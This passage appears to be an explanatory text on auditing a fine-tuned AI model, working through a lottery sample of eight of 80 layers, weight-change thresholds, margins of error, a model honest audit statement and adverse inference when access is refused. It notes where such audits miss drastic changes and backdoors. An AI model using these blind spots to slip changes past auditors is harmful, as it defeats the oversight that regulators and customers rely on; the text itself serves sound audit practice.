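| The model has no backdoor of any kind | No level of access is enough in general | No choice of parts is enough | What each search covered |
| Customers get the model that the auditor tested | A commitment to all the weights, and proofs of replies | Random replies to ordinary accounts, chosen after the developer has sent them | The share of replies checked, and the changes that the proofs can't detect |

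An auditor can deliberately choose which parts to examine for the claims about familiar lies and about an existing backdoor, because neither claim covers layers the auditor hasn't seen.

### An audit of eight layers

Suppose an auditor cleared an 80-layer model in May, and the developer has since fine-tuned it. In December a regulator asks how much the model has changed, whether any layer has changed drastically, and whether the model is safe. The developer will release the weights of eight layers from both versions and allow unlimited queries. It published a commitment to the original version in May and has now published one to the fine-tuned version.

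The auditor divides the model into four blocks of 20 layers and draws two layers from each by public lottery, so every layer has a one in ten chance of selection and each layer drawn represents ten. The auditor decides against always including the first and last layers, which are often unusual, because that would leave only six places for the lottery. If all eight layers turn out normal under the chosen design, the auditor can rule out that 25 or more layers were drastically changed. With the first and last layers always included, the same result could rule out only 30 or more.

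Before the lottery, the auditor also decides that a change of more than 3% in a layer's weights, measured by the size of the difference relative to the size of the original weights, will count as drastic. Fixing the threshold in advance prevents either side from adjusting it to suit the result. The lottery and the measurements produce the following:

| Block | Layers drawn | Change in weights |
|---|---|---|
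| 1–20 | 7 and 15 | 0.8% and 1.0% |
| 21–40 | 24 and 33 | 1.4% and 2.0% |
| 41–60 | 46 and 58 | 1.1% and 1.5% |
| 61–80 | 65 and 74 | 0.6% and 0.8% |

The average is 1.15%. The differences within the four pairs give a standard error of about 0.09 percentage points. Because there are only four pairs, the auditor multiplies this by about 2.8 instead of the usual 2, which gives a margin of error of 0.26 points.

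Even this wider margin assumes that no unseen layer changed far more than the sampled ones, which the auditor can't check. If one unseen layer had changed by 40%, the true average would be about 1.6%, well outside the margin, and the random draw would probably have missed that layer. The auditor therefore has to state the assumption next to the estimate.

The auditor also sends the model 3,000 requests, drawn at random from a published pool, through ordinary customer accounts. None produces a harmful reply. An honest statement could then read:

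> The developer has updated the model that we cleared in May. After the developer committed to the weights of both versions, we drew eight of the 80 layers by public lottery, two from each block of 20. The developer released all eight, and they matched its commitments. The weights in these layers changed by between 0.6% and 2.0%. We estimate that the average change across all 80 layers is 1.15%, give or take 0.26 percentage points, assuming that no layer changed far more than the ones we saw. None of the eight layers changed by more than 3%, the limit we had set in advance. We are 95% confident that no more than 24 of the 80 layers exceeded this limit, but if only one did, we had a 90% chance of missing it. We also sent 3,000 random requests from our published pool and received no harmful replies. We are 95% confident that at most one in 1,000 requests from this pool would produce a harmful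 reply, but we did not verify that the replies came from the weights to which the developer had committed. We did not search for backdoors, and nothing here is evidence that the model has none. We cannot say whether the model is safe. The developer read this statement before publication and removed nothing.

The regulator gets a fairly precise answer about the average change, a weak answer about drastic changes, and only a small part of an answer about safety. If it needs to know that no layer changed drastically, it should ask the developer to run the same comparison on all 80 layers and release only the 80 percentages, with proof that they came from the committed weights.

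If the developer had refused to release layer 33, the auditor would have had to report the refusal and count that layer as drastically changed. Brundage and colleagues recommend such adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditing standards already do. Each sampled layer represents ten, so the refusal would raise the estimate of drastically changed layers from zero to ten.

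If the developer had chosen the eight layers, the auditor could still publish the eight measurements and the result of the 3,000 requests. But the auditor would have to drop the estimate for the whole model and the limit of 24 layers, and could say only that between 0 and 72 layers had changed drastically.
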